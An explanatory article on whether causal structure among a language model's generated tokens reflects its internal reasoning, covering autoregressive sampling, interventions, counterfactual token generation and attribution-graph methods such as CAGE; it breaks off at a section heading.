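# Whether causal structure among the tokens a language model generates reflects its internal reasoning or only statistical co-occurrence

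## How a language model produces tokens, and the three kinds of structure at issue

A large language model is a neural network that continues text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It is autoregressive, meaning that it produces one token at a time and draws each from a probability distribution that it computes from all the tokens before it. A token graph represents these dependencies, with a node for each token and an arrow wherever an earlier token influenced a later one.

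Researchers use token graphs to explain how a model reached its answer, but they disagree about whether the graphs can do that. The arrows might reflect the model's internal reasoning, or only which words tend to appear together in its training text. Part of the disagreement is about evidence, but much of it comes from the word "causal", which researchers apply to facts about the world, relations between words, events inside the network, and a part of the network's architecture that has little to do with the other three.

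Suppose someone gives a model the prompt "The barn alarm rang at midnight. Should the neighbours shut their windows?" and the model writes "A fire broke out, and smoke filled the yard. Yes." For simplicity, each word here counts as one token, though real models split some words into several.

### One generation step

Suppose the model has generated "A fire broke out, and". The prefix is all the text so far, including the prompt. The model produces the next word in one pass through the network.

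The network first turns each token of the prefix into a vector, a list of numbers that encodes the token's identity and position. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each of which updates them. The vector at a given token's position in a given layer is called a hidden state. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (Xiao and Zhu, 2026) lists 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers for the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3, and 96 layers and hidden states of 12,288 numbers for OpenAI's older GPT-3.

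Most large language models are transformers, in which each layer has two parts. The feed-forward part processes each position separately. The attention part moves information between positions and is the only component in which tokens interact, as the textbook *Alice's Adventures in a Differentiable Wonderland* (2024) points out. Any influence "fire" has on "smoke" must therefore pass through attention.

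Attention works as follows. From the hidden state at each position the network computes three further vectors, a query, a key and a value. To update position p, it multiplies the query at p with the key at each position j up to and including p, and divides by the square root of d, the number of entries in a key. It then applies the softmax, a function that turns any list of numbers into positive weights that sum to one:

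weight(p, j) = softmax over j of (query at p · key at j / √d)

The network multiplies each value by its weight, sums the results, applies one more matrix multiplication, and adds the output to the hidden state at position p. A layer runs several of these calculations, called attention heads, in parallel, each with its own learned matrices. At the word "and", one head might put most of its weight on "fire" and another on "alarm".

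After the last layer, the network multiplies the hidden state at the final position by a matrix with one column for every token in the vocabulary, then applies the softmax again. This gives a probability for every possible next token, which might be 0.3 for "smoke", 0.1 for "flames" and nearly 0 for "marmalade". A separate procedure then picks one token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt always gives the same text. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, often after a temperature setting has sharpened or flattened them. The chosen token is added to the prefix, and the network runs again to produce the next one.

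The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities at each step:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

This formula is an identity of probability theory that holds for any set of variables in any order, including back to front, so its left-to-right order does not by itself show that earlier tokens cause later ones. The order matters in a language model because the generation procedure fixes each token before computing the next.

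The network's architecture enforces the same order. Before the softmax, the network sets the attention scores for all later positions to minus infinity, so their weights are exactly zero. (Setting the scores to zero would fail, because the softmax exponentiates them and e⁰ is 1.) Engineers call this a causal attention mask, which is an unfortunate name. *Breaking Symmetry When Training Transformers* (2024) explains in a footnote that "causal" refers here only to the built-in assumption that future inputs should not affect past ones. The mask determines which influences are possible, but not which of them occur. A graph based on the mask alone would have an arrow from every word to every generated word after it. The barn example would have 165 arrows, and any other text with a twelve-word prompt and a ten-word reply would have the same ones.

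### What persists between steps

The tokens persist. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, put this as a recursion. If Sₖ is the token sequence after k steps and M is the model, then

Sₖ₊₁ = Sₖ ⊕ M(Sₖ)

where ⊕ means "append". Their analogy is a person who must solve a problem on a whiteboard, whose memory vanishes every ten seconds, and who may add one word to the board before it does. Anything the person wants to use later has to go on the board.

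In practice, the software also stores the keys and values for the prefix in a key-value cache, so that it doesn't have to recompute them at each step. This cache adds no information beyond what the tokens already determine. For a fixed model, the stored vectors are a deterministic function of the prefix, as *Sequential KV Cache Compression via Probabilistic Language Tries* (2026) shows, and all the randomness in them comes from the choice of tokens. In *The Residual Stream Is All You Need*, Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested six models of 135 million to 4 billion parameters. They generated 30 tokens greedily with and without the cache, and got identical text every time. They also showed that the network can rebuild keys and values exactly from the hidden states, except in layers that attend only to a sliding window of recent tokens, where rebuilding the keys also requires the token's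 position within the window. The models are small by current standards, but the argument depends on their architecture, not their size.

The tokens can determine everything that happens next and still show little of it. Similarly, the digits of a large number determine its prime factors, but few people can read the factors off the digits. The hidden state at "fire" depends on every earlier word as well as "fire" itself, so it may hold an intermediate result that no word expresses, and later positions can draw on that result directly through attention. The whiteboard analogy understates this access, because the person in the room loses their earlier thoughts for good, whereas the network gets its earlier hidden states back exactly, either from the cache or by recomputing them.

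This matters most when a model writes out intermediate steps, called its chain of thought, before its final answer. In the barn example, the sentence about fire and smoke is a very short chain of thought, and "Yes" is the answer. Writing such steps improves performance on complex tasks because, as Levy and colleagues explain, the network's depth limits how much computation a single pass can do, and writing down a result lets the next pass build on it.

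### Causal graphs, interventions and confounders

A causal graph is a diagram whose nodes are variables. An arrow from A to B means that A is a direct cause of B, and a chain of arrows from A through other nodes to B means that A is an indirect cause of B. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* traces this kind of modelling to the 1920s, and especially to the American biologist Sewall Wright.

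Unlike a correlation, an arrow from A to B means that setting A to a different value would change B in at least some circumstances. Setting A in this way is called an intervention. The change has to come from outside the system and not from A's usual causes, but a person need not make it; the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes an intervention as "simply an appropriately exogenous causal process". It is easy to intervene on a language model's text. A researcher replaces "fire" with "fight" and lets the model continue from "A fight broke out, and". If the probability of "smoke" as the next word falls from 0.3 to 0.001, the word "fire" was affecting that probability.

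Co-occurrence is a weaker relation than causation. Two things co-occur when they tend to appear together, whatever the reason. One common reason is a confounder, a cause that affects both although neither affects the other. *Causal Parrots* (Zečević, Willig and colleagues, 2023) cites the well-known correlation of 0.791 between countries' chocolate consumption per head and their Nobel laureates per head. National wealth plausibly raises both, without the chocolate having any effect on the prizes.

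An alarm in the prompt can be a common cause, as national wealth is. Imagine a thousand replies to a thousand different prompts, some about alarms and some about village fêtes. Replies that contain "fire" will contain "smoke" more often than the rest do. Some of that association would appear even if "fire" had no influence on "smoke", because both words are more likely after a prompt about an alarm than after one about a fête. Changing only the word "fire" while keeping the prompt the same rules out this explanation, but counting replies does not by itself, however many there are. Zečević and colleagues cite a theorem, from the tradition of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, that observations cannot uniquely settle causal claims without some causal assumptions.

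### World, words and network

With these terms in hand, three structures come apart that the sentence about the barn runs together.

The most familiar of the three kinds of structure consists of causal relations in the world. Burning hay gives off smoke, whether or not anyone has written about it. A language model learns such facts mostly from text. Zečević and colleagues illustrate this with altitude and temperature. One can infer that higher places are colder from pairs of measurements or read it in an encyclopedia. Both sources reflect the same physical fact, but what a text states may not be true. Texts also don't always state causes. *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2025) considers a training corpus that omits many causal relations and more often describes which events tend to co-occur.

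Dependence among the generated tokens is a relation between words. For example, changing "fire" to "fight" changes the chance that "smoke" will follow. This differs from the relation between a fire and its smoke, because arrows between generated tokens always follow the order of writing, and a writer can mention the effect before the cause. In "Smoke filled the yard, because a fire had broken out," the arrow in the token graph runs from "smoke" to "fire", even though the fire caused the smoke.

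Some kinds of data correspond more closely to real events than prose does. Math (2026), in *SEQ2CAUSE*, applies autoregressive models to event logs, such as the trouble codes a vehicle emits before a breakdown. He also uses the example of fire and smoke, to distinguish whether fire causes smoke in general from whether a particular fire caused particular smoke at a later moment. In these logs, each token stands for something that happened, and the tokens follow the order of events. Prose has neither property, so a method that recovers real causes from a log may not recover them from a paragraph.

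The internal mechanism behind this dependence is the computation through hidden states, attention heads and learned features (patterns in the hidden states that represent something, such as burning) by which "fire" raises the probability of "smoke". Very different mechanisms could produce the same dependence. In one network, a head might attend to "fire" and raise the probability of words that often follow it in the training text, such as "smoke", "brigade" and "engine". In another, the middle layers might combine "barn", "alarm" and "fire" into a representation of a burning building, from which later layers infer what a burning building gives off. Replacing "fire" with "fight" might lower the probability of "smoke" by the same amount in both networks. The prompt "A hydrogen fire broke out, and" might reveal a difference, since hydrogen burns with almost no smoke, or the difference might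 show only in measurements of the hidden states.

Both networks pass the intervention test. In the one that works by word association, "fire" is a cause of "smoke" because changing the first word changes the second, and this effect comes from their co-occurrence in the training text. "Causal or merely statistical" is therefore a poor way to divide the possibilities. A dependence between tokens can be an effect of one word on another and still provide little information about fires, or about anything worth calling reasoning.

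### Three views of the token graph

On one view, the graph traces the model's reasoning. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, follow its arrows from the answer back through the written steps to the prompt, though they call the graph an abstraction and not a direct interpretation of the internal computation. A rival view is that the graph records the statistics of text or, more broadly, of the data-generating process, which is whatever produced the sequences. Math accordingly treats a model's probabilities as evidence about what causes what in that process. Levy and colleagues hold that the tokens carry the computation from one step to the next without describing it. On their view, the sentence about the fire could help the model arrive at "Yes" without being faithful, that is, without correctly representing what produced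 the answer.

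## What it means to call one generated token a cause of another

A token can have a large effect on the answer by one measure and almost none by another, so the arrows in a token graph mean little until someone defines them. The definition starts from a causal model of how tokens are generated, which is unusually easy to write down because engineers built the process and know everything that goes into it.

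### Generation as a structural causal model

A structural causal model is a set of variables and equations. Each equation gives one variable as a function of its direct causes, and variables without an equation get their values from outside. Simmons (2025), in *Heads or Tails*, treats text generation this way. The outside variables are the prompt tokens and one random number between 0 and 1 for each step. Every generated token has the equation

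tokenᵢ = Sample(P(next token | token₁, …, tokenᵢ₋₁), rᵢ)

where P is the network's next-token distribution, rᵢ is the random number and Sample is a fixed rule. One such rule lays the vocabulary along a line from 0 to 1, gives each word a stretch as long as its probability, and picks the word on which rᵢ falls. In the barn example "smoke" might occupy the stretch from 0 to 0.3 and "flames" the stretch from 0.3 to 0.4, so a random number of 0.2 produces "smoke". All the chance in the process now sits in the random numbers, which are independent of the prompt and of each other.

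*Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2024) uses separate equations for the network and the sampler, the procedure that picks the token. The separation matters because the same network can behave quite differently with another sampler. Simmons considers a network that, when asked to flip a coin, gives "Heads" a probability of 0.51 and "Tails" 0.49. With greedy decoding it always answers "Heads", while with sampling it is a nearly fair coin. Under greedy decoding, an edit to the prompt that raised "Heads" from 0.51 to 0.99 would change nothing, but one that lowered it to 0.49 would change every answer. It is therefore usually safer to measure a token's effect on the probabilities than on the text.

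### Observing a prefix and forcing it

Observational data are normally a poor guide to causes, as the chocolate and the Nobel prizes showed. Language models are an exception in one important respect. Let s be a complete prefix, T the next token, U the noise at that step, and f the network and sampler together, so that T = f(s, U). Someone who merely observes that the model has produced s should expect the next token to follow

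P(T = t | prefix = s) = P(f(s, U) = t | prefix = s) = P(f(s, U) = t)

The last step is valid because the prefix depends only on the prompt and on earlier noise, so it carries no information about U. Now suppose a researcher forces the prefix to be s, by typing it in. Pearl's notation for an intervention is "do", and the equation for T gives

P(T = t | do(prefix = s)) = P(f(s, U) = t)

With fixed weights, a model produces the same next-token distribution after "A fire broke out, and" whether it wrote those words itself or someone pasted them in. So if two complete prefixes differ in a single word and lead to different next-token distributions, that word has a causal effect on the model's output, and no confounder can explain the difference.

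The formula for observation requires that the prefix can occur. The softmax gives every token a nonzero probability, so plain sampling could in principle produce any text. Greedy decoding and samplers that keep only the most likely tokens can't produce some prefixes, so the researcher has to force those.

Methods for finding causes in event logs use similar reasoning but need a further assumption. *TRACE* (Math and Lienhart, 2026) conditions on the full history of a log to block confounding, as does Math's later work. Because these methods are meant to identify causes in the process behind the log, they require the assumption that the log omits no common cause. A vehicle's trouble codes could easily omit one, such as cold weather. The assumption holds by construction for a network's effect on its own output, provided that the prefix contains everything the network takes in.

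### When the equality fails

Sometimes the prefix leaves out something that affects the tokens that follow. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. In records that show only the expert's choice and the result, opening box 1 is followed by the prize every time. Someone who opens box 1 without knowing where the prize is gets it half the time. The probability of finding the prize in box 1 is therefore 1 when we observe the expert choosing that box and 1/2 when we force the choice, because the prize's location affects both the expert's choice and the outcome. Once the location is known, the two probabilities are equal.

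The same thing can happen with a chatbot. Suppose its operator tells it which box holds the prize in a hidden instruction before the user's text, and a researcher sees only the replies. "I open box 1" always comes just before "and find the prize". If the researcher forces "I open box 1" regardless of the hidden instruction, the reply will mention a frog half the time. A transcript with its beginning cut off poses the same risk. Earlier text that the network itself ignores does not, because it can't affect the next token.

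A different failure occurs if a network is trained on the expert's records with the location left out. After "I open box 1", this network predicts the prize with probability 1, no matter who wrote the sentence. Observing the sentence and forcing it give the same prediction, which is wrong half the time. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion because the system treats its own guess as evidence about the world. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) points out that retraining on the correct distribution removes the delusion. We can therefore use the equality to learn what affects the network's output, but not to judge whether the output is right.

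Selection can also create dependence where there is no effect. Imagine a model that writes the results of two coin tosses, each "Heads" half the time, with the second independent of the first. A filter throws away replies that contain no "Heads". Three equally common replies survive: Heads–Heads, Heads–Tails and Tails–Heads. Among them, a first "Tails" always precedes "Heads", while a first "Heads" precedes another "Heads" only half the time. The first toss appears to influence the second, but the filter did all the work. A service that generates several replies and shows only the highest-scoring one selects in a similar way. So does beam search, a decoding method that extends several candidate texts at once and keeps the most probable, which makes the survival of an early token depend on later ones. (Simmons leaves beam search out of his model for simplicity.)

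Finally, the equality says nothing about bare correlations between pairs of words, which leave out the rest of the prefix altogether.

### Three effects of one word

The effect discussed so far is on the next token. Most researchers care about the effect on an answer that comes much later, so they must decide how to treat the text in between.

In the barn example, suppose the model writes either "fire" or "fight", then a clause about either smoke or shouting, then "Yes" or "No" to shutting the windows. The probability of "Yes" depends on both choices:

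| | Clause about smoke | Clause about shouting |
|---|---|---|
| "fire" | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| "fight" | 0.8 | 0.1 |

Suppose also that the model writes about smoke 90% of the time after "fire" and 10% of the time after "fight".

The total effect of the word is how much it changes the probability of "Yes" when the model regenerates everything after it. With "fire", that probability is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.86. With "fight", it is 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.17. The total effect of writing "fire" instead of "fight" is therefore 0.69.

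The direct effect is the difference the word makes when the later text stays as it was. It is 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1 if the original reply had a clause about smoke, and 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 if the clause was about shouting.

A researcher can also randomise the later text, for example by using a fair coin to choose between smoke and shouting, regardless of which word came first. The effect of the first word is then the average of its two direct effects, 0.25. Math and Lienhart simulate interventions on intermediate events for a related purpose, to detect delayed effects in logs.

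None of these numbers is the single correct measure of a word's effect. The total effect correctly measures how much difference writing the word made, but it doesn't show whether the answer depended on the word itself or on what the word led the model to write next. The direct effect separates the two, but measuring it involves some odd texts, such as one where a fight is followed by smoke filling the yard. A network's behaviour on text it would almost never produce may be a poor guide to its behaviour on text it is likely to produce. Randomising avoids relying on a single continuation, but it tends to create even more of these odd combinations.

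We also can't calculate the total effect of "fire" on "Yes" just by combining the effects of the individual arrows. Measured on the original reply, "fire" raises the probability of smoke by 0.8, smoke raises the probability of "Yes" by 0.4, and "fire" adds 0.1 directly. Multiplying along the path and adding the direct arrow gives 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.42, well short of 0.69, because the effect of smoke depends on which word came before it. Anyone who follows arrows back from an answer to the prompt, as Walker and Ewetz do with attribution graphs, has to account for this dependence.

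Chatzi and colleagues measured both a total and a direct effect in Llama 3 8B-Instruct. They had the model invent census records that listed each person's attributes in a fixed order, with sex near the start and income near the end, and kept the 114 records of people with an income. To measure the total effect, they changed a person's sex and let the model rewrite everything after it. To measure the direct effect, they kept the attributes in between, such as marital status and occupation, and let the model rewrite only from income onwards. By both measures, changing a man to a woman left most incomes the same or lowered them, and changing a woman to a man left most the same or raised them. The total effect varied more from person to person. Yet men and women had the same median income in the original records, so a reader who only compared the two groups might have concluded that sex had no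 effect. This is one small model and a small sample, but it shows that causes can't be reliably inferred from whether a correlation is present.

### The word and its position

Replacing a word also changes the hidden states at its position and at every later one, but the information those states carry from the prompt may remain.

Suppose that at the position of "smoke", the network uses "barn" and "alarm" from the prompt to compute that the neighbours should shut their windows, and a later layer at the final position retrieves this result through attention. Replacing "smoke" with "dust" might change nothing, because the network would do the same computation at the same position. The answer would then depend on the computation at that position but not on which word is there. Deleting the word tests something different, because it also removes the position's hidden states and moves every later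 token one place earlier.

The token-level model has no separate equations for hidden states, which are part of the function that turns a prefix into a distribution. An arrow from "alarm" to "Yes" counts as direct in the token graph if changing "alarm" affects "Yes" when all the words in between are held fixed. That influence may still run through the hidden states at those words. To find the route inside the network, researchers have to intervene on the hidden states themselves.

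### Three networks with the same output

A small arithmetic example shows how much edits to the text can reveal. The question Q is "Add 3 and 4, then double the result." The model writes a step S, which is "7", and then an answer A, which is "14". Consider three networks that all write the correct step, decode greedily, and differ only in how they get the answer:

| | How it computes A | A when S is 7 | A when S is forced to 9 |
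|---|---|---|---|
| Network 1 | doubles S by column addition, carrying digits | 14 | 18 |
| Network 2 | adds and doubles the numbers in Q, ignoring S | 14 | 14 |
| Network 3 | looks S up in a memorised list of doubles | 14 | 18 |

If each network answers all hundred versions of the question that use two digits from 0 to 9, the two sets of transcripts will be identical, and A will be twice S in every transcript. For Network 2, this perfect correlation is entirely due to a confounder, since the numbers in the question determine both the step and the answer. Conditioning on Q doesn't distinguish the networks either, because they never write a wrong step, so S never varies for a given question.

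Forcing S to 9 has no effect on Network 2's answer but changes the other two networks' answers from 14 to 18. The total and direct effects of S are the same here because no words come between the step and the answer. If the networks sampled their tokens instead and occasionally wrote "9" by mistake, a researcher could learn the same thing by waiting for those mistakes. Observing a token and forcing it are equivalent, so the text that follows has the same distribution whether the network wrote the "9" by mistake or a researcher inserted it.

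Editing the tokens cannot distinguish Network 1 from Network 3 if the memorised list covers every number that could fill the step. The two networks give the same answer to every question and every forced step, so any token graph built from their responses will be the same. Chatzi and colleagues model the entire network as one function from prefixes to distributions, and these two networks are the same function. However, they compute their answers differently. When Network 1 doubles 7, it carries a 1 into the tens column, and setting the hidden state that holds the carried digit to zero would change its answer from 14 to 4, whereas Network 3 has no carried digit to change.

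The conclusion about Network 2 also needs care, because a different network could respond to the edit in the same way. It might check the step against the question, use the step if it is right, and start again from the question if it is wrong. This network would answer 14 when the step is forced to be 9, as Network 2 does, even though it ordinarily takes its answer from the step. An edit shows how a network treats edited text, and concluding that it treats its own text the same way requires a further assumption.

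### What this particular reply would have been

All the effects described so far are differences between probabilities. But people often want to know whether, in a particular run where the model wrote "fire" and then "smoke", it would still have written "smoke" if it had written "fight" instead of "fire". This is a counterfactual question about a single run, whose outcome depended partly on chance.

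Chatzi and colleagues argue that finding out what a model would have written if one word had been different requires changing that word and reusing the sampler's original random numbers. In their example, a model names blue as its favourite colour and adds that it is the colour of the sea. Replacing "blue" with "purple" and sampling afresh might produce a reply that thanks the user for asking, but the difference could come from the new colour or just from new random numbers. With the original random numbers, the reply might instead continue that purple is the colour of lavender.

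Ordinary samplers don't keep their noise, so the team built one that can reproduce it. It uses the Gumbel-max trick, which adds an independent random number Uₜ, drawn from a bell-shaped but lopsided distribution called the Gumbel distribution, to the log-probability of every token t in the vocabulary. The sampler then picks the winner:

token = the t with the largest value of log P(t) + Uₜ

This produces each token with exactly the probability the network gave it. To generate a counterfactual, the software edits the text and reuses the original Uₜ at each later step.

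The choice of sampler matters because two samplers can match the same probabilities and give different counterfactuals. Chatzi and colleagues chose Gumbel-max because it has a property called counterfactual stability, which means that after an edit, a different token can replace the original one only if its probability has grown by a larger factor than the original's. If "A" wins with probabilities of 0.6 for "A" and 0.4 for "B", and an edit changes these to 0.7 and 0.3, "A" must win again. Each token's score changes by the logarithm of the factor by which its probability changed, so a token that was behind can't overtake the winner by gaining less. The sampler that lays tokens along a line lacks this property. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4, and a random number of 0.55 picks the middle one. If an edit changes the probabilities to 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, the same random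 number picks the last token, even though the middle one has gained more in proportion.

The team tried the method on a story that Llama 3 8B-Instruct had written about Captain Lyra, who finds a golden island and loses everything. They changed her name to Maeve and regenerated the rest. The story diverged after a few words when they used fresh noise. When they reused the original noise, it stayed the same until she reached the island, then ended happily with the return of her lost love. In a larger test, they replaced single words in replies to 2,000 questions. Reusing the noise kept the new text closer to the original than fresh sampling did in both models they tried. The method was designed to do this, so the result doesn't show that the models "would have" written these replies under any other sampler. The team acknowledge that the answer depends on the choice of sampler and that stability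 may not suit every purpose.

*Gumbel Machine* (2026) has since applied the idea by replaying recorded noise to produce variants of student writing, and *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (2026) extends the causal model to an agent acting in an environment. In *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*, Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) object that such methods favour the original token even when its meaning has changed. In their example, an agent in a text game meets a bear and picks option 2, which is to hide. In another scene a lion approaches, and option 2 is to face it. Because the agent chose "2" with the bear, a token-level method makes "2" more likely with the lion, and so treats a cautious choice as evidence for a reckless one. Pona and colleagues propose carrying over the meaning of the choice instead of the token.

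In *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, Beckers (2026) rejects the Gumbel method because it fits neither of what he considers the two coherent ways to describe a sampler. Taken literally, a sampler is a deterministic program that computes its "random" numbers from a seed, which may be something as arbitrary as the time of day. What the program would have written given another prompt could then depend on when it ran. Alternatively, one can idealise the sampler as truly random, which is how people intend it to work. Beckers objects that the Gumbel method includes the sampler's noise in the causal model, as the literal description does, but also assumes that one can swap in a more convenient sampler and still be describing the same language model.

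In his example, a language model says "yes" with probability 0.3 after one prompt and 0.6 after another, and it has just said "yes" to the first. Two deterministic models with hidden noise fit these probabilities equally well, but one implies that the language model would certainly have said "yes" to the second prompt, and the other implies that it certainly would not have. The network's probabilities alone aren't enough to determine which is right.

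Beckers therefore drops the hidden noise and treats each token as a chance event whose probabilities depend on the tokens before it. We then learn from the actual run only that these earlier tokens were followed by this token. The outcome stays the same if the earlier tokens do, but if any of them changes, it is a fresh draw from the new distribution. Every token of a reply depends on the whole prompt, so changing the prompt makes every token a fresh draw. One can therefore find out what the model would have generated for a different prompt by running it on that prompt, even if it is a commercial model whose sampler is secret. Beckers proves the result for changes to the prompt, but the same rule covers an edit in the middle of a reply, where the tokens before the edit stay and the rest are regenerated.

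Beckers accepts that stability is useful for some purposes, such as comparing several models with fewer samples, but he thinks it hinders explanation. A good counterfactual explanation finds a small change to the prompt that leads to a very different reply, and a method biased towards similar replies makes such changes harder to find. If someone wants stability, Beckers would impose it openly by restricting which outcomes count, rather than by choosing a sampler that adds other biases. In one of his examples, a model gives the middle one of three possible answers. A new prompt then makes that answer impossible and gives the other two probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6. Stability rules out neither of them, but the Gumbel method changes their probabilities to 0.35 and 0.65, and nothing in the original run justifies that change.

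The disagreement is over whether the randomness in sampling stays fixed when we imagine a different prompt. Suppose a model picks a number from 1 to 1,000 with equal probability, and rewording the request leaves those probabilities unchanged. Under counterfactual stability, the model would certainly have picked the same number with the reworded request, whereas on Beckers's account the chance is one in a thousand. Chatzi and colleagues can fairly reply to the charge of changing the subject that, for a system that runs their sampler, the replayed text is exactly what it would have produced. But that result doesn't carry over to a model with another sampler.

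The dispute matters for a token graph of a single reply, but not for one that summarises many runs, because averaging the replayed outcomes over all possible noise gives the same probabilities as fresh sampling. For a single reply, replaying the Gumbel sampler with its recorded noise gives a yes-or-no answer to whether this "smoke" would have appeared without that "fire". Beckers's account gives only a probability of 0.999 that the next word after "fight" would have been something other than "smoke".

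## The view that dependencies among tokens trace the model's reasoning

If a language model writes out intermediate steps, those steps are among the inputs to its answer, and it may be unable to solve a hard problem without them. If someone traces the answer back to the earlier tokens that influenced it most, then traces those tokens back in the same way until reaching the prompt, the path should pass through the steps that produced the answer.

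People often write up an argument in a different order from the order they thought of it in. A model is less able to do this, because each step can affect everything it writes afterwards. Even a badly explained step is part of the process that leads to the answer. Whether we can recover that process by tracing influence backwards depends largely on how well we can measure one token's influence on another.

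### Building a graph from attribution scores

Most earlier methods for explaining a reply measured only the prompt's direct influence on each generated token. In the earlier example, where a network adds 3 and 4, writes "7", and doubles it to get "14", such a method would attribute none of the "14" to "3" and "4", because they influence it only through the "7". Walker and Ewetz built CAGE (Context Attribution via Graph Explanations) to include this indirect influence.

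CAGE starts from an existing attribution method, which gives every earlier token an attribution score, a number estimating how much it contributed to one generated token. Walker and Ewetz tried five such methods. The simplest, called perturbation, replaces a sentence with end-of-text tokens and measures how far the log-probability of the later text falls. Context length probing makes the same replacement but measures the change in the whole next-token distribution. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for two distributions P and Q is

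D(P‖Q) = sum over t of P(t) × log(P(t) / Q(t))

and is zero only when they are identical. ReAGent replaces text with the predictions of a second language model, so that the altered input looks more natural. Integrated gradients leaves the words alone and works on the vectors that represent them. It moves from a meaningless baseline to the real input in 20 steps, and at each step multiplies the input by the gradient, which is the rate at which the output changes as the input changes slightly. The fifth method multiplies these scores by attention weights.

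Whichever method supplies the scores, CAGE puts them in a table T with a row for each generated token and a column for each earlier one. It sets negative scores to zero, then divides each row by its sum:

A(i, j) = max(T(i, j), 0) / sum over k of max(T(i, k), 0)

The entries of A are the weights of the arrows, and the weights into any generated token add up to one. Suppose the prompt has two tokens, p1 and p2, and the model generates g1 and then g2, with these weights:

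| | from p1 | from p2 | from g1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| into g1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | – |
| into g2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 |

The total influence of p1 on g2 is its direct weight plus the product of the weights along the route through g1, which gives 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.83. For p2 it is 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.17. Counting only the direct weights would make p1 look twice as important as p2, whereas CAGE makes it look almost five times as important.

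In a longer reply there are too many routes to list, but matrix algebra adds them up in one step. If A is a square matrix with a row and a column for every token, then A² holds the total weight of all routes made of two arrows, A³ does the same for three arrows, and so on. The sum is

Y = A + A² + A³ + … = A(I − A)⁻¹

where I is the identity matrix. The series ends because arrows only point forwards in time, so no route can have more arrows than there are generated tokens. One can also picture a random walk that starts at g2 and steps backwards, choosing each parent with a probability equal to its weight. It ends at p1 83% of the time and at p2 17% of the time. Every walk must end somewhere in the prompt, which is why the totals for the prompt tokens always add up to one. To explain several generated tokens at once, CAGE adds their rows of Y together.

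*Tracing the Evidence* (2026) similarly adds up direct and indirect routes in models that process images as well as text, and also scores the intermediate tokens. A token's score is (1 + In) × Out, where In is the total influence that reaches it and Out is the total influence it passes on to the answer. With the weights in the table, g1 would score (1 + 1) × 0.7 = 1.4 and p1 would score 0.83, so the intermediate step would rank above anything in the prompt.

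### Do indirect routes improve the explanation?

Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE on Llama 3 models with 3 and 8 billion parameters and Qwen 3 models with 4 and 8 billion. For each attribution method, they compared CAGE's totals with the older approach of adding up direct influences from the prompt. They worked mostly with whole sentences, averaging the scores between tokens where necessary.

One of their tests used arithmetic word problems with added filler that read "Unrelated sentence." They assumed that a good explanation of the final answer should spread its weight fairly evenly over the real sentences. Their coverage metric is the fraction of real sentences whose share of the weight is between half and one and a half times an equal share. With four real sentences, that range is 0.125 to 0.375. CAGE had better coverage in 17 of 20 comparisons, and the average improvement was 40%. The largest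 improvement was for ReAGent on the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, where coverage rose from 0.196 to 0.458. In the other three comparisons, all with gradient-based methods, CAGE's coverage was slightly lower.

A second kind of test removes sentences from the prompt one by one, starting with those that have the most weight in the explanation, and tracks the probability of the original output. If those sentences matter to the output, the probability should fall early. Walker and Ewetz ran two versions of the test on the word problems and on two other datasets. In one, the model had to list three of the nine facts in the prompt. The other, MorehopQA, has questions that require several steps, such as how many letters lie between the first and last letters of a film director's first name. CAGE did better in all 120 comparisons, with an average improvement of 16% on the word problems and 11% on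 the other two datasets. The abstract reports average gains in faithfulness of "up to 40%", but that number comes from the coverage test.

*Tokengeist* (2026) adds evidence from long conversations in which a model acts as an agent. One of its scoring methods, ContextCite, randomly hides about half of the earlier passages, repeats this 64 times, and fits a linear model to the changes in the target's probability. Applying the scores recursively, to trace each influential passage to its own sources, improved every metric for all four models. Tracing indirect influence therefore helps even when the scores don't use attention weights or gradients.

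These are good reasons to include indirect routes when looking for the parts of a prompt that matter. They are weaker evidence that the arrows between the steps are correct, because Walker and Ewetz scored only the totals for the prompt. A graph in which g2 draws 0.83 directly from p1, 0.17 directly from p2, and nothing from g1 would get the same score as the graph in the table. The coverage test also assumes that the model solved the problem by using every sentence about equally. If the model took a shortcut and ignored one, an accurate graph would score lower.

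Walker and Ewetz also examined individual graphs. In one example, the prompt contained five facts and the model repeated the second, third and fifth. When they used CAGE to explain the last two sentences of the reply, it also gave weight to the second fact in the prompt. They interpreted this as the model keeping track of which facts it had already used so that it would not repeat them. That may be right, but the second fact could also receive weight without any such tracking. If the last two sentences depend on the first sentence of the reply for any reason, CAGE also gives weight to the fact that the model copied into that first sentence.

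*Info Lens*, an online toolbox for exploring language models, lets anyone draw a graph of this kind. Its developer tried the approach on text that Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, generated when asked about the capital of the state containing Dallas. Researchers at Anthropic had made this question well known by tracing a circuit for it inside a network. The method scores tokens by simple gradients, follows the arrows through the generated text, and discards weak arrows. The developer found the result much more structured than expected and thought it resembled a "reasoning trajectory", but was unsure whether such graphs would be useful for anything beyond visualisation.

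The caution is sensible because discarding weak arrows makes almost any graph look tidier, and the result comes from one question put to one small model. The question also can't distinguish reasoning from memorisation, because "Dallas", "Texas" and "Austin" appear together so often in ordinary text that a memorised association could produce a clean path from the first to the last as easily as reasoning could.

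### Sentences that steer the rest

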